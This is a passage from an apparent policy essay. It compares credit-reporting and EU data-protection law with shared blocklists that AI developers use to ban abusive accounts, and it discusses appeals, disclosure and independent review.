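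A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them so and name the bureau that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything in it. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute on to the company that supplied the information. It has to correct or delete anything that proves wrong and delete anything it can't verify. The rule on unverifiable information is stricter than GIFCT's general policy in 2022, which was to keep hashes whose original material no longer existed.

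A supplier that finds a mistake must report the correction to the other nationwide bureaus that received the same information. If the person asks, the bureau must also notify companies that recently received the faulty report. If the bureau later restores a deleted item, it must tell the person. A shared AI blocklist would need a similar rule, because a recipient with an old copy could resubmit it as though it were new.

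When a borrower disputes a credit record, the procedure depends heavily on the lender that supplied it, which investigates its own claim. A lender that checks the dispute against the same faulty record may confirm the mistake. An AI developer could likewise confirm a mistaken blocklist entry by checking an appeal against the same induced evidence that led to the listing.

The Act mainly covers decisions about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters, so someone banned by an AI company probably can't rely on it. AI developers could adopt similar rules voluntarily. They would find it harder to explain their entries than credit bureaus do, because a distiller that learns how it was detected may use that information to avoid detection, a risk that doesn't arise when a credit bureau discloses a late payment.

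### European rules on scores and personal data

Spam blocklist operators and GIFCT have both argued that the recipient of a list, not its operator, makes the decision that affects the user. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but it treated the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions.

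The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

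By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose software labels an account as abusive could be responsible for the decision if other companies routinely ban whomever it lists. The court did not consider blocklists, however, and the comparison is weaker if an analyst investigates the account before sharing it, because the decision is then not purely automated. A judge might also find that losing access to a chatbot is not significant enough, though a programmer who lost access to every leading model at once would have a stronger argument.

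Other parts of the GDPR apply even when a person wrote the entry, if it contains personal data such as an email address. People can demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them. A company that corrects or erases data must inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. A company that receives someone's data from elsewhere normally has to tell that person within a month and say where the data came from. It may withhold this notice if giving it would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing, and companies that fight abuse are likely to rely on that exception. A pattern of words that identifies nobody is not personal data, so these rights don't help someone whose prompts match it.

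### Whether the Digital Services Act covers AI assistants

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more specific rights against online services. A company that hosts users' content has to explain why it removed something or closed an account, which rule it applied, and whether it used automated means. Larger online platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If the complaint fails, the user can take the dispute to an independent body.

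These duties were written for services that store or publish what users post, and they fit AI assistants only partly. OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the DSA's complaint procedure. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law, without specifying which.

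On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to the end of September, more than four times the threshold of 45 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

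These new duties apply to the service as a whole and do not give a banned user an additional right to appeal. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is also unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. But the risk assessments and audits could examine wrongful bans, and perhaps the company's use of outside blocklists, if regulators considered them a risk to users' rights.

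Even a user with full DSA rights might not learn about a shared entry. The company must give the facts behind its decision, but the law doesn't expressly require it to disclose that a competitor's warning prompted the investigation. The independent bodies also have little involvement with AI so far. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the services it covers as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

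### Explaining a block without helping abusers

Companies have a good reason to say little about how they detect abuse. Li and colleagues want email blocklists to remove innocent senders early, but they advise providers never to show applicants the messages that led to an entry. Two providers, Surriel and Manitu, did so on request, and the researchers warn that attackers could use this to discover decoys. Similarly, if Anthropic told distillers that it had noticed the coordinated timing of their requests, they could vary the timing in their next campaign. An operation with thousands of accounts can sacrifice some to find out what a company detects.

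Much of the information an innocent person needs is of little use to an abuser. A banned abuser already knows that someone has noticed them, and will probably change their card and email address whatever the notice contains. The company could tell the user that their payment card matched an entry another developer added in August for suspected reselling, without revealing which conversations that developer examined or how it linked the accounts. An innocent user could then reply that the card was stolen that month or belongs to a family plan.

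A notice can sometimes reveal too much. If only two people knew about a plan, one who received a precise notice might work out that the other had reported it. A company that secretly watches an account to identify a larger network also can't notify the user without ending the investigation. It could delay the notice and set a date by which it must either tell the user or drop the restriction.

If the company can't show the evidence to the user, it can show it to an independent reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of the agency's assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data produced the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to submit it to a court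 or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

An independent reviewer can do very little without access to the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube by the time of its first report, but had decided only 29 because YouTube had not shared the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. By contrast, Meta fully answered 24 of the Oversight Board's 26 questions in the Colombian cartoon case, and the Board could explain what had gone wrong, although it had to keep the number of removals secret.

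For AI developers, the reviewer would need to see both the contributor's original evidence and the records of the company that imposed the ban. It would also need the authority to have an entry removed from the list, or it would repeat the failure of Meta's internal appeals. Users' conversations can be very private, and some contain information about weapons or security flaws, so the reviewer would need strict security and staff with the right expertise.

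Cost is another obstacle, but probably not a decisive one. If each of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic took ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours in six months, or roughly 70 full-time employees. Investigating a complicated account could take much longer. An outside reviewer could limit its caseload to permanent bans that involved a shared entry and that the company had already upheld.

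Automatic expiry requires no explanation, so it is especially valuable for restrictions that users can't see. But someone who depends on a service for work may not be able to wait a month, and an attacker who caused one false entry may be able to cause another soon after it expires. A company may also reasonably want to keep a record for many years of someone who tried to build a biological weapon. In such a case, an independent reviewer should examine the evidence when the company shares the entry, whether or not the person appeals.
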